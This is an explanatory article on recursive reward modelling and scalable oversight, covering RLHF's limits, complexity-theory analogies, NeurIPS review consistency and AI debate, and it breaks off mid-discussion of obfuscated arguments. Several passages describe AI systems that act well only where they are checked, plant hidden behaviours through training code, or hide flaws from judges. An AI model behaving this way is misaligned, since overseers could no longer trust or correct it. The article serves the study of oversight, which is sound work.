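# How far recursive reward modelling can scale

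## What is recursive reward modelling, and what limit is in dispute?

Recursive reward modelling (RRM) is a proposed way to train artificial intelligence (AI) on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers group it with other methods for supervising AI on such tasks, known as scalable oversight. People train one AI on work they can judge themselves, then use it to help them judge the work of a more capable AI, which in turn helps them judge a still more capable one, and so on. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

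Recursive reward modelling (RRM) is still largely a proposal. Jan Leike, the lead author, said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that the recursive part existed only as an idea. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reported no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The argument over how far RRM can scale is therefore mostly about a proposed procedure, and experiments have covered only some of its parts.

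### Learning from human ratings

Recursive reward modelling (RRM) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method now used to get an AI to behave as people want. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. There is no such score for a good email or a well-run business, so in RLHF people provide the reward by rating what the AI does.

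Raters usually look at two outputs and say which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such comparisons avoid the inconsistency of the marks people would otherwise give. A separate AI, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and turns its predictions into scores. The main AI then trains against those scores, without a person watching each attempt. Leike's later essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions this way, was trained for about 300,000 episodes using about 50,000 comparisons.

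The rater does not need to be able to do the task. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike says he can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip, though he cannot do one himself. But the rater does need to notice when the reward model is wrong. In the Atari game *Hero*, where shooting spiders earns points, an agent learned to stand close to a spider, fire, and turn so that the shot went the other way. The reward model kept rewarding these shots even though they missed. A person watching could see the miss and correct the reward model with new feedback. This correction depends entirely on human judgement, so it stops working when a person cannot understand the output.

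Leike and colleagues give several reasons why that might happen. Machine code for an x86 processor is too technical, a folded protein is too complex, and the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem arrive long after the rating is needed. A patient expert with good tools might work through the machine code, but expertise can't make the gene's effects arrive sooner. In all these cases, the rater can still give a rating and the reward model can still learn to predict it, but the model then learns what looks right to someone who can't tell whether it is right.

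Some experimental evidence suggests that plain RLHF will fail here. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described work at OpenAI in which a small model stood in for the human rater and a larger model learned from its labels. The larger model clearly outperformed the small one on a range of ordinary language tasks, but hardly improved on it at reward modelling, the task that matters for RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that human ratings will fail to draw out what a smarter-than-human model can do. He also noted that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models.

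### How the recursion works

At step 1, the user trains an agent, A1, on human feedback alone. At each later step k, the user trains agent A(k) and A(k−1) helps the user evaluate it. This help can be background information, a summary of a large dataset, an interpretation of A(k)'s internals, or the answer to a sub-problem the user has set. The user with this help is called the assisted human, and the reward model for A(k) learns to predict the assisted human's judgments.

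Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes fantasy novels. Someone has to read a novel to rate it properly, so 50,000 comparisons, the number used for InstructGPT, would mean up to 100,000 readings. The user therefore starts by training assistants for narrower jobs. One summarises the plot, and others check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop or assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and someone who knows a book can tell a good plot summary from a bad one, so ordinary reward modelling is enough to train the assistants. The user then trains the novel-writing AI. It produces two drafts, the assistants report on both, and the user picks one based on the reports. The reward model learns from that choice.

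The assistants that help a person judge a novel do not write novels themselves. Short accounts of the method tend to blur this distinction. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes an agent A that learns to write code and then helps a person judge the code of a stronger agent B, which goes on to help with agent C, as though writing and judging were the same skill. In the 2018 version, the agents may well be copies of a single underlying model, but they have different tasks. The method scales only if each assistant A(k−1) has a simpler task, in a narrower domain, than the agent A(k) it helps to judge. This in turn assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

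A user would plan this tree of tasks from the top down. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike describes the process for an AI that designs computer chips. The user lists what matters in a chip, such as its speed and how it handles heat, and assigns each item to an assistant. The user then asks how to judge each assistant's report, and keeps splitting the work until a person can judge every remaining task directly. In the novel example, a long report on the characters might itself need an assistant to find passages that contradict it. Training starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. Running the whole tree on every draft would be slow, so a reward model learns to predict the tree's evaluation, and the novel-writing agent trains on those predictions.

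The user's list has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether chapters copy existing books, nothing in the reward discourages copying, and training may push the author toward it. Leike and colleagues hope to handle this with further agents, one to propose how to split up the evaluation and another to look for what the split leaves out.

They compare the arrangement to a company. Each manager judges only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and raises or cuts their salaries. Managers are themselves judged on their teams' performance, and so on up to the chief executive. The user is involved at every level, teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to judge, and giving the chief executive instructions. If everyone is competent, such a company can do things that no single person could do or even assess in a short time. But in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*,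 Leike guessed that evaluation in human institutions gets worse higher up the hierarchy, and wondered whether anyone has a good way to tell what good economic policy is.

With each step the user does a smaller share of the judging. The user can check A1's plot summaries in full, but when judging a finished novel with the help of many reports, the user may do little more than decide how much a dull middle section matters beside a good ending. This is deliberate. Leike and colleagues expect the user to leave more and more detail to automated systems once the user trusts them, and Leike describes the ambition as having machines do the cognitive labour of evaluation while people express their preferences. He also says it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistants, because after the first level or so they do work that the user cannot check directly.

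### Two close relatives

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then trains to reproduce the combined answer by itself. Leike and colleagues count RRM as a version of this scheme that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. An RRM agent may therefore do anything that the assisted human rates highly, including things no person would have thought of. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats this as both a gain in performance and a possible danger.

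*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of debate in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI said the most true and useful things. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An RRM assistant, by contrast, has no opponent and earns its reward by helping the user evaluate.

### What the limit might be

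According to BlueDot Impact, the objection to RRM is that it shares RLHF's fundamental limits, even though it improves RLHF and may extend the period in which RLHF is enough. Assistants change what the rater knows, but a person still has to choose between the two drafts. If that person can understand neither the drafts nor the reports on them, the choice carries no useful information. The ceiling is the point beyond which an assisted human can no longer reliably tell good outputs from bad ones.

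A limit on how far RRM can scale would be a serious defect by the standard of the 2018 paper. Leike and colleagues wanted techniques that keep working for agents with superhuman performance in a wide variety of domains, and they wrote that any solution that fails to scale along with its agents "can only serve as a stopgap". They did not promise that RRM would meet this standard, and Leike later conceded, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that it will not scale indefinitely. That leaves open what the limit would be. People who expect one may mean a limit on tasks, capability or cost, and evidence for one of these may not bear on the others.

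The task version holds that humans cannot reliably judge some tasks, however good their help. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave moral philosophy as a likely case. He could rate an AI's book on the subject for novelty, interest and intuitive sense, but real progress in ethics would mean changing his own values in the right direction, and he did not know how to evaluate that. A more recent and more worrying candidate is AI safety research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about whether the next AI is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Splitting up a safety assessment produces many questions like this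 one, and experts may disagree about the pieces as much as about the whole. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful wherever each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. Their argument is a reason to doubt RRM on these tasks, but well short of a proof that it fails. A limit of this sort would have little to do with how capable the AI is. Even if an AI novelist were mediocre, reports on its plot and prose could not settle whether readers will still love its book in a century.

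On the capability version, assisted judgement works until AI reaches some level of ability and then fails, perhaps on most tasks at once. Leike pictures a graph in which the tasks AI can do get harder as it progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate unaided stays flat. Assistance raises the human line. The dispute is over whether that line can keep rising as fast as the AI improves, given that the assistants improve too. Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he thought a human expert could plan the evaluation of many tasks to a depth of three or five levels, after which people might no longer know how to break the evaluation down. He said that training an agent to propose the breakdown was a matter for the very far future. In his talk, Leike also raises the possibility that a capable system may understand better than its supervisors which tasks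 they can't evaluate, and do as it likes on those while behaving well on everything else.

The cost version of the limit is that people can judge the output but probably won't pay to have it judged. Leike and colleagues already asked whether a realistic budget could buy enough feedback, and they wanted aligned agents to be no more expensive and no less capable than the alternatives. The performance or money given up by using only AI outputs that can be shown to be safe is usually called the alignment tax. If a sound verdict on each draft costs more than hiring a novelist, a publisher will be tempted to skip the verdict. Some of this pressure already exists in software. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they argue that the volume could overwhelm human oversight long before the code exceeds what experts can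 understand. In the leading open-source AI projects they examined, output has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. Those figures describe people reviewing code under time pressure, which RRM is supposed to relieve by having assistants do the reading. How much it helps depends on how many hours of human work remain at the top of the chain, since cheaper computing doesn't reduce those hours.

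## Why might the method keep scaling, and what would have to be true?

The case for scaling RRM without limit resembles a proof by induction. A mathematician can prove that something is true of every whole number from 1 up by showing that it is true of 1, and that whenever it is true of one number it is also true of the next. Leike and colleagues suggested that one could argue in the same way that every agent in a series is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its user intends.

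People train the first agent, A1, on work they can judge themselves. Suppose that agent A(k−1) is aligned. Its help is then honest and good enough for the user to judge the work of A(k). The reward model learns from those sound judgements, and training against it aligns A(k), which can then help with A(k+1). The same reasoning applies for any k, so if every step works, there is no limit to how far RRM can scale.

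Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions behind the proposal. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They believed this because most people learn what others want, and because machine learning had already learned other concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. The second is that, for many of the tasks people want done, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

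The step from A(k−1) to A(k) needs more than these two assumptions. Four conditions have to hold each time:

- Judging A(k)'s work is easier than producing it, and by enough that the user and A(k−1) can manage it together.
- The task of A(k−1) is simpler than the task of A(k).
- The breakdown of the evaluation leaves out nothing that matters.
- The errors that slip through stay bounded from one agent to the next.

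If the assistants' tasks weren't simpler than the original task, the breakdown might never end. Checking a novel's spelling is simpler than writing the novel. But suppose a user wants to judge an AI's argument that a new system is safe, and the only useful assistant is one that writes its own equally long and subtle safety argument. The user would then have two arguments they can't judge. For RRM to scale indefinitely, it must be possible to break down every harder task that AI learns to do, eventually, into pieces a person can judge.

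Completeness is hard to check for a different reason. Listing what to check is itself a producing task, so any advantage that judges have over producers doesn't help. Judging whether a given candidate is acceptable is different from listing everything that would be acceptable, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes how large language models silently leave things out of such lists. Leike and colleagues wanted a second agent to look for omissions. This would help, because a user can usually see that an omission matters once it is pointed out. But if that agent finds nothing, the user still can't tell whether the list is complete or the agent overlooked something.

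Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate. The rest of the case depends mainly on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it, for which they drew on the theory of computation.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how the work a computer must do grows with the size of a problem. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known methods, which is impractical for large networks, but checking a proposed trip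 is quick. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

Ordinary reward modelling looks like a problem of this kind. The agent proposes a behaviour x, and the user says whether it passes. If φ(x) means "x passes", the agent is trying to show that some x satisfies φ, written ∃x φ(x).

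RRM adds an assistant, which adds a second quantifier to the formula. The agent proposes a plan x, the assistant names the worst flaw y it can find, and the user decides whether the plan survives that flaw, written φ(x,y). A plan is good if it survives every possible flaw, so the agent must find an x such that φ(x,y) holds for all y. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y φ(x,y).

For example, suppose an AI has to write the night rota for a hospital ward with three nurses, Ana, Ben and Carla. The ward needs a nurse on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday nights, nobody may work more than two nights, and the rota must still work if any one nurse falls ill. Here x is the rota, y is the nurse who falls ill, and φ(x,y) is true if every night still has a nurse.

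The AI first puts Ana and Ben on Monday and Tuesday, and Carla alone on Wednesday. The assistant names Carla. The user looks at Wednesday, sees nobody there, and rejects the rota. The AI then tries Ana on Monday and Tuesday, Ben on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Carla on Wednesday and Monday. Every night has two nurses, so at least one is left each night whichever nurse the assistant names. The user accepts this rota.

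With three nurses, the user could have done this alone. In a hospital with 500 nurses, where any three might be ill at once, there are 20,708,500 combinations to consider. The user still needs to check only one of them, as long as the assistant has picked the worst.

More agents allow more levels. For example, the hospital might accept a rota with gaps if it can always find a replacement, so the task would be to find a rota x such that, for every absence y, there is a replacement z who can cover the shift. Leike and colleagues say that a recursion of depth k can deal with problems that have k such alternations between "there is" and "for all". Complexity theorists call the series of problem classes with increasing numbers of alternations the polynomial hierarchy. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), researchers in scalable oversight generally assume that what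 people want from an AI falls within this hierarchy, which would give people a way to certify its answers.

Leike and colleagues argued that the widespread belief that P and NP differ supports Assumption 2. They also argued that RRM might cover a very general range of tasks, because mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers.

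### What the analogy takes for granted

The hospital example works because the assistant names the right nurse. If it names Ana when the weak point is Carla, the user checks Ana's absence, finds every night covered and accepts a bad rota. Under the formula, the plan must survive every y, but in practice the user tests only the y the assistant suggests. The two tests are equivalent only when the assistant is close to the best possible, and a learned assistant may not be. The main agent also needs to be close to the best possible, because it has to find a good x as well as avoid bad ones, and it too may fall short.

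The formal version also makes a larger, implicit assumption that the user can always work out quickly whether φ(x,y) is true. A user can see at a glance that Wednesday is empty. But if an assistant reports that a novel's ending betrays its theme, the user has to decide whether it does, and whether that would be a fault. In the safety research that Bowkis and colleagues describe, experts may disagree about a point even after someone has raised it. The method reaches its ceiling when the assisted human can no longer settle φ, but the analogy assumes a human who always can. The mathematics shows how far a small amount of reliable judgement could stretch, but it can't show whether that judgement is reliable on hard tasks, which is what the two sides disagree about.

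The polynomial hierarchy also requires each x and y to be short compared with the size of the problem, so the user can at least read it. That condition may not hold when we move from hospital rotas to all of mathematics. Mathematicians often make claims about all numbers, however large. A counterexample could have more digits than anyone could read in a lifetime, so stating it would not help a human judge. Debate theorists have worked on arguments too long to read, but the 2018 analogy alone does not cover them.

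### Is judging easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people usually conclude too much from P and NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then checking is easier than solving only among problems where checking is already known to be easy.

In Wentworth's counterexample, producing something is easier than judging it. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

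One commenter under the post answered that the user can reject an output. If the user asks for a program that halts and receives one whose halting depends on a deep unsolved question, the user can ask for a simpler program. Another commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, but checking one means finding its factors, which is very hard when the number is large. Here the user can ask for the two primes as well, since whoever made the number can supply them. Leike and colleagues take a similar approach to yes-or-no questions, where they concede that Assumption 2 fails. Writing "yes" takes no effort, and judging whether it is right may take as much work as answering the question. If the user also demands an explanation, judging the response usually becomes easier than producing it.

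This is a good reply to Wentworth's example, but it changes the claim. The new claim is that judging is easier than producing both an answer and evidence that a person can check. This depends on such evidence existing and on the AI being able to put it into words.

People use the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one to refer to several different facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates a computational gap, which comes from the computation needed to search for a solution, from a factual one. Most people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it, but that is because of how memory works, not computational complexity. The number of right answers also matters, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check other answers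 by comparing them with it. If there are many, the producer needs only one, while the judge must be able to tell right from wrong across the whole range, including borderline cases. A simple rule is sometimes enough for this, as when the task is to name an odd number, but there is no such rule for judging a novel. An author can stay within a familiar style, while the judge has to assess whatever style the author chooses.

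In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues mostly from everyday examples that judging work is easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and if those judgements were worthless, firms that skipped them would have outcompeted the rest. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* similarly compares the years a team of engineers needs to write the code behind a site like Instagram with the short time anyone needs to see whether the site works.

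These examples are real, but they aren't a random sample. Sports have rules and scoreboards so that spectators can follow them, and Leike himself says that a game nobody could judge would not be worth watching. Wentworth similarly argues that people tend to pay others for work whose results they can check, so they have little experience of delegating work they can't check.

Consumer products provide evidence on both sides. Leike points to nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients on the label. Buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. Wentworth thinks most goods are closer to supplements than to smartphones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he thoroughly researched any of the things in his house, such as his desk, fridge or water bottle, he would usually find it worse than it should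 be, in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment work by AI to go wrong for the same reason.

One commenter replied that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds clever features he had missed. Neither he nor Wentworth counted cases, so both are reporting impressions. A more useful reply is that Wentworth is attacking a different claim from Leike's. Leike's argument depends on judging being easier than producing, which may well be true, since a buyer who misses a fault in a fridge would do far worse at building one.

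The reply that judging a task is easier than doing it is good enough for someone deciding whether to buy a fridge, but it does less to support RRM. The induction needs the assisted human to be good enough at judging A(k), and judging can be easier than doing while both are too hard for them. If they cannot see a fault, nothing in the reward discourages it, even if they would have been worse at doing the task.

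Wentworth also argues that most real problems are outside NP. He can't write down a test that a fridge would pass only if it were the best one for him by his own long-term values. His more telling example involves 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. The launch fails, and the worker who made a backup connector has no idea whether his part was to blame. Finding out would be a large project in itself. Commenters objected that choosing a fridge is not a mathematical problem, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is in NP. If they are right, the belief that P and NP differ has no bearing on choosing fridges or on most of the work people would want RRM to supervise. The connector example is a problem for Leike and colleagues' comparison with a company in which managers judge their staff by results, because a good or bad overall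 result may reveal very little about who caused it.

There is less direct evidence about AI than there are everyday examples, but some of it supports Leike's view. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. Human annotators marked each step of a model's solution as right or wrong, and the model then marked its own steps. All three models marked a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right, with exceptions on a few problems. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures. Scoring higher means that the model could find some of its own mistakes. Because the test relies on human annotators to decide which steps are right, it covers only problems that people can still judge.

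### What peer review shows

Leike's most detailed example is academic peer review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, might take more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 hours in total, with four reviewers spending three hours each. He writes that separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting papers rated for talks 94% of the time. He calls this an incredibly high rate of agreement, given that authors put in about a hundred times as much effort as reviewers.

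The figures come from *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), run by the conference's organisers. They sent 882 submissions to two independent committees, neither of which knew about the other. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195. The committees disagreed on 203 submissions, or 23%, which confirms Leike's figure of 77% agreement.

Both committees rejected most papers, however, so they would often have agreed by chance. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed on 65% of them, so that is the fair baseline for the 77% agreement. Leike also compares the 77% with the 70–80% agreement among people who rated outputs for OpenAI. But two raters choosing the better of two outputs would agree only half the time by chance, so their agreement is further above chance than the committees'.

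The 94% figure is even weaker. It seems to assume that the conference accepted only papers picked for talks. One committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with just 3 in common. They would have agreed on about 94% of decisions because both would have rejected almost everything. The figure could be misread to mean that each committee nearly always accepted the papers the other picked for talks, but each rejected more than half of the papers the other had picked for a spotlight, a short talk.

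| Papers counted as accepted | Agreement between committees | Agreement expected by chance | Chosen by both, out of all chosen by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 77.0% | 64.9% | 99 of 302 |
| Papers picked for talks only | 94.6% | 94.1% | 3 of 51 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that if a conference were much more selective, a second review would overturn a larger share of its acceptances. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the full account of the NeurIPS experiment, reports that even at the actual acceptance rate, about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review. Consistency has probably not improved since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated from public scores that two committees at ICLR, a similar conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with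 no clear trend. Huang's method somewhat overestimated reviewers' consistency when applied to the NeurIPS experiment.

Leike's point partly holds, because reviewers learned something about 1,000 hours of work from twelve hours of reading. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. But the committees were much better at agreeing on what to reject than on what was outstanding, and an agent that already writes decent papers can only learn to write better ones if its judge can tell the difference. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, since two committees can agree and both be wrong.

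The organisers' survey of committee members suggests where assistants might help. Nearly half the responses described a borderline paper that could have been accepted or rejected. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. An assistant could plausibly catch such problems. As Leike says of code, deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. In a third group, the committees knew the same facts but disagreed about how much the work was worth, and it is harder to see how an assistant would settle those cases.

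Leike treats this as evidence, though not proof, that research on AI alignment is also easier to judge than to do. He adds that if it weren't, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. That is true, but convincing people is easier than being right, and researchers could agree to adopt a mistaken solution. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts that judging alignment research might be easier than producing it, but objects that judging it is still difficult. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods. He hopes that a great deal of this work would help with the conceptual work that they can't check in either way.

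### When the producer wants to fool the judge

Leike also lists cases where the principle fails. You can sign your name in a second, but someone else may struggle to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but without the key it is very hard to tell that the data was ever a picture of a dog. Judging the encrypted data would be trivial if the producer handed over the key, but it stays hard if the producer is unwilling to.

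Leike concedes that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. Superhuman Go programs have turned out to have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. An AI that writes code for training other models could plant a hidden behaviour in them by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would find nothing wrong with the code.

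Reviewers often find out what code does by running it, but if the code might attack the computer it runs on, they have to understand it first. Leike says that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in someone else's. He cites Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting problem. By this theorem, no method can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program will do.

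The debate under Wentworth's post also covered deceptive work. Wentworth thought the "send it back" reply failed there, because an adversary would look for work that fools the judge, and a fooled judge doesn't send anything back. He added that peer review looks easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If they faced execution for missing one, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter who had proposed sending programs back answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either.

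That commenter's main answer was to apply the principle again. Attackers have the advantage of hiding a flaw in one place while defenders have to search everywhere. But in RRM an AI would do the searching, and a security hole is easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that even lay people could usually understand the trick soon after someone showed it to them. He asked for an example of a flaw that people could not recognise even with help.

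Another commenter saw a gap in this. An assistant that points out flaws can lead people to fix them one by one, but when it stops, they have to decide whether the work is now safe or the assistant has missed something. A further comment compares this to the difference between NP and co-NP, the class of problems where a "no" is easy to check but a "yes" may not be. If a plan contains a secret message, the message itself is a short proof that it does, but there may be no short proof that a plan contains none. Similarly, Carla's name was enough to show that the first hospital rota was bad, but no single name could show that the second was good.

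For many tasks, a practical solution is to require work in a form that leaves little room to hide anything. Another participant observed that most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML. They accept a much simpler format instead. A user of RRM could likewise accept only short programs, standard methods or arguments with every step written out. It is uncertain whether the most capable AI could do its best work under such rules.

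### A rule for most tasks, an induction for every step

Assumption 2 is about "many tasks", but a proof by induction requires every step to hold. If a claim about whole numbers passes from each number to the next except from 57 to 58, induction proves it only up to 57. Similarly, RRM needs judging to be manageable at every step, and for every part of the evaluation that matters.

Even if the principle holds for 95% of tasks, the chance that it holds for all of ten tasks picked at random is only about 60% (0.95^10), and for twenty tasks it falls to 36%. Users evaluating a result would instead look for a breakdown that avoids questions they can't answer. A good breakdown might avoid nearly all of the exceptions, but to find it, users would have to know which questions they can't answer.

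Training can also tolerate some bad judgements. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports evidence that models still learn when the check on their work makes a controlled number of errors, although approving bad work generally does more damage than rejecting good work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that where no exact check exists, choosing outputs by an approximate one raises their quality on average but doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular output. A better average is good enough for an AI that writes novels, but the induction requires more, because the user has to rely on A(k−1) when judging A(k).

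Which outputs the judge gets wrong also matters. Its average accuracy on papers that people wrote in good faith may not hold for papers from an AI trained to get its papers accepted. If one argument in a thousand is wrong but convincing, an AI that tries enough arguments can find such arguments and learn to produce more of them. Leike accepts that training can over-optimize any measure of research quality, but expects some measures to stay useful for a while before that happens. This is a reasonable basis for hoping that a few steps of RRM will work, but a weak one for expecting an unlimited number to.

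Even where judging work is always easier than producing it, the difference has to be big enough for the assistant to help judge the agent's work. Suppose, crudely, that a single number measures ability, and that judging a piece of work takes 80% of the ability needed to produce it. An assistant as capable as the agent then has more than enough ability. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* considers this case, and Leike expects assisted humans to have an advantage over similarly smart AIs. But if each new agent is 50% more capable than the last, and the assistant is the previous agent, the assistant has only 67% of the new agent's ability, less than the 80% it needs. The user can fix this by training in smaller steps or by using copies of the newest model as assistants. Neither helps with tasks where judging the work takes at least as much ability as producing it.

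The best protection is a judge who knows when to refuse to approve work. Leike would throw out any work that an AI can't support with evidence, even if it happens to be right. If assisted humans can do this reliably, they never train an agent on judgements they had no basis for making, and the induction still holds for the remaining tasks. But RRM then no longer reaches every task. Leike acknowledges that people would have to do the refused tasks themselves or find another way to supervise them.

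## Can an assisted human check an argument too long to read?

In the hospital example, the assistant named one nurse and the user looked at one night of the rota. Other work is harder to reduce to a single check. The argument that a large program is safe may run to thousands of steps, too many for anyone to read. RRM can handle such work only if a person can trust a huge argument after looking at a small part of it.

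Most of the theory on this question is about debate, where an opponent has a reason to look for the flaw. An RRM user relies on assistants, rather than an opponent, to point out the part of the argument that matters.

The hope is that the person can follow one disputed branch of the argument and ignore the rest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI has written a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer objects to one line of the trace, where the function calls a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the debate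 by looking up the version, which takes a minute.

If the change is sound, its author can defend any branch the reviewer attacks. If it has a bug, the author must eventually say something false on some branch, and the reviewer has to steer the debate to that branch.

### What unlimited debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that, in principle, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two debaters with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, and solving its problems may take exponentially many steps.

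Suppose a debater says that a computation of 2^100 steps ends in "yes". The debater states what the computer's memory would contain at the halfway point. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two halves must contain an error, and the opponent picks a half that does. The debater then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and the opponent picks again. After 100 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check.

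Barnes and Christiano later extended the result with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent about an earlier statement. The copy has no information about which branch the debate has followed since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit that branch. With this rule the judge can decide problems in NEXP, where even checking a solution can take exponential time.

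The judge may not have to look at much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. One debater writes out the judge's own calculation, the other points to a step, and the judge checks that step. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, which is close to the best case. The number in its proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations in the judge's calculation, plus 3, so the judge would need to inspect about 43 bits for a calculation with a trillion operations.

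All of these results depend on unlimited computing power, which lets the honest debater find any flaw, however well the other side has hidden it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges. The physics questions included one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words in two senses, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them, including by adding cross-examination. They couldn't save a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate to question later, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

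One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after all the changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which nearly every step was true. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong.

To build such an argument, the debater starts with the answer to defend and picks a related subclaim. The subclaim should be likely to be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also be substantial enough that, if it is false and the other side doesn't challenge it, it helps prove the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends these new claims in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

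The method is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that seems as likely to be true as false. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together prove F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, since logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. Nobody in the debate knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater can split both claims again using new statements, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. Fourteen rounds of splitting give 16,384 claims, only one of which is false.

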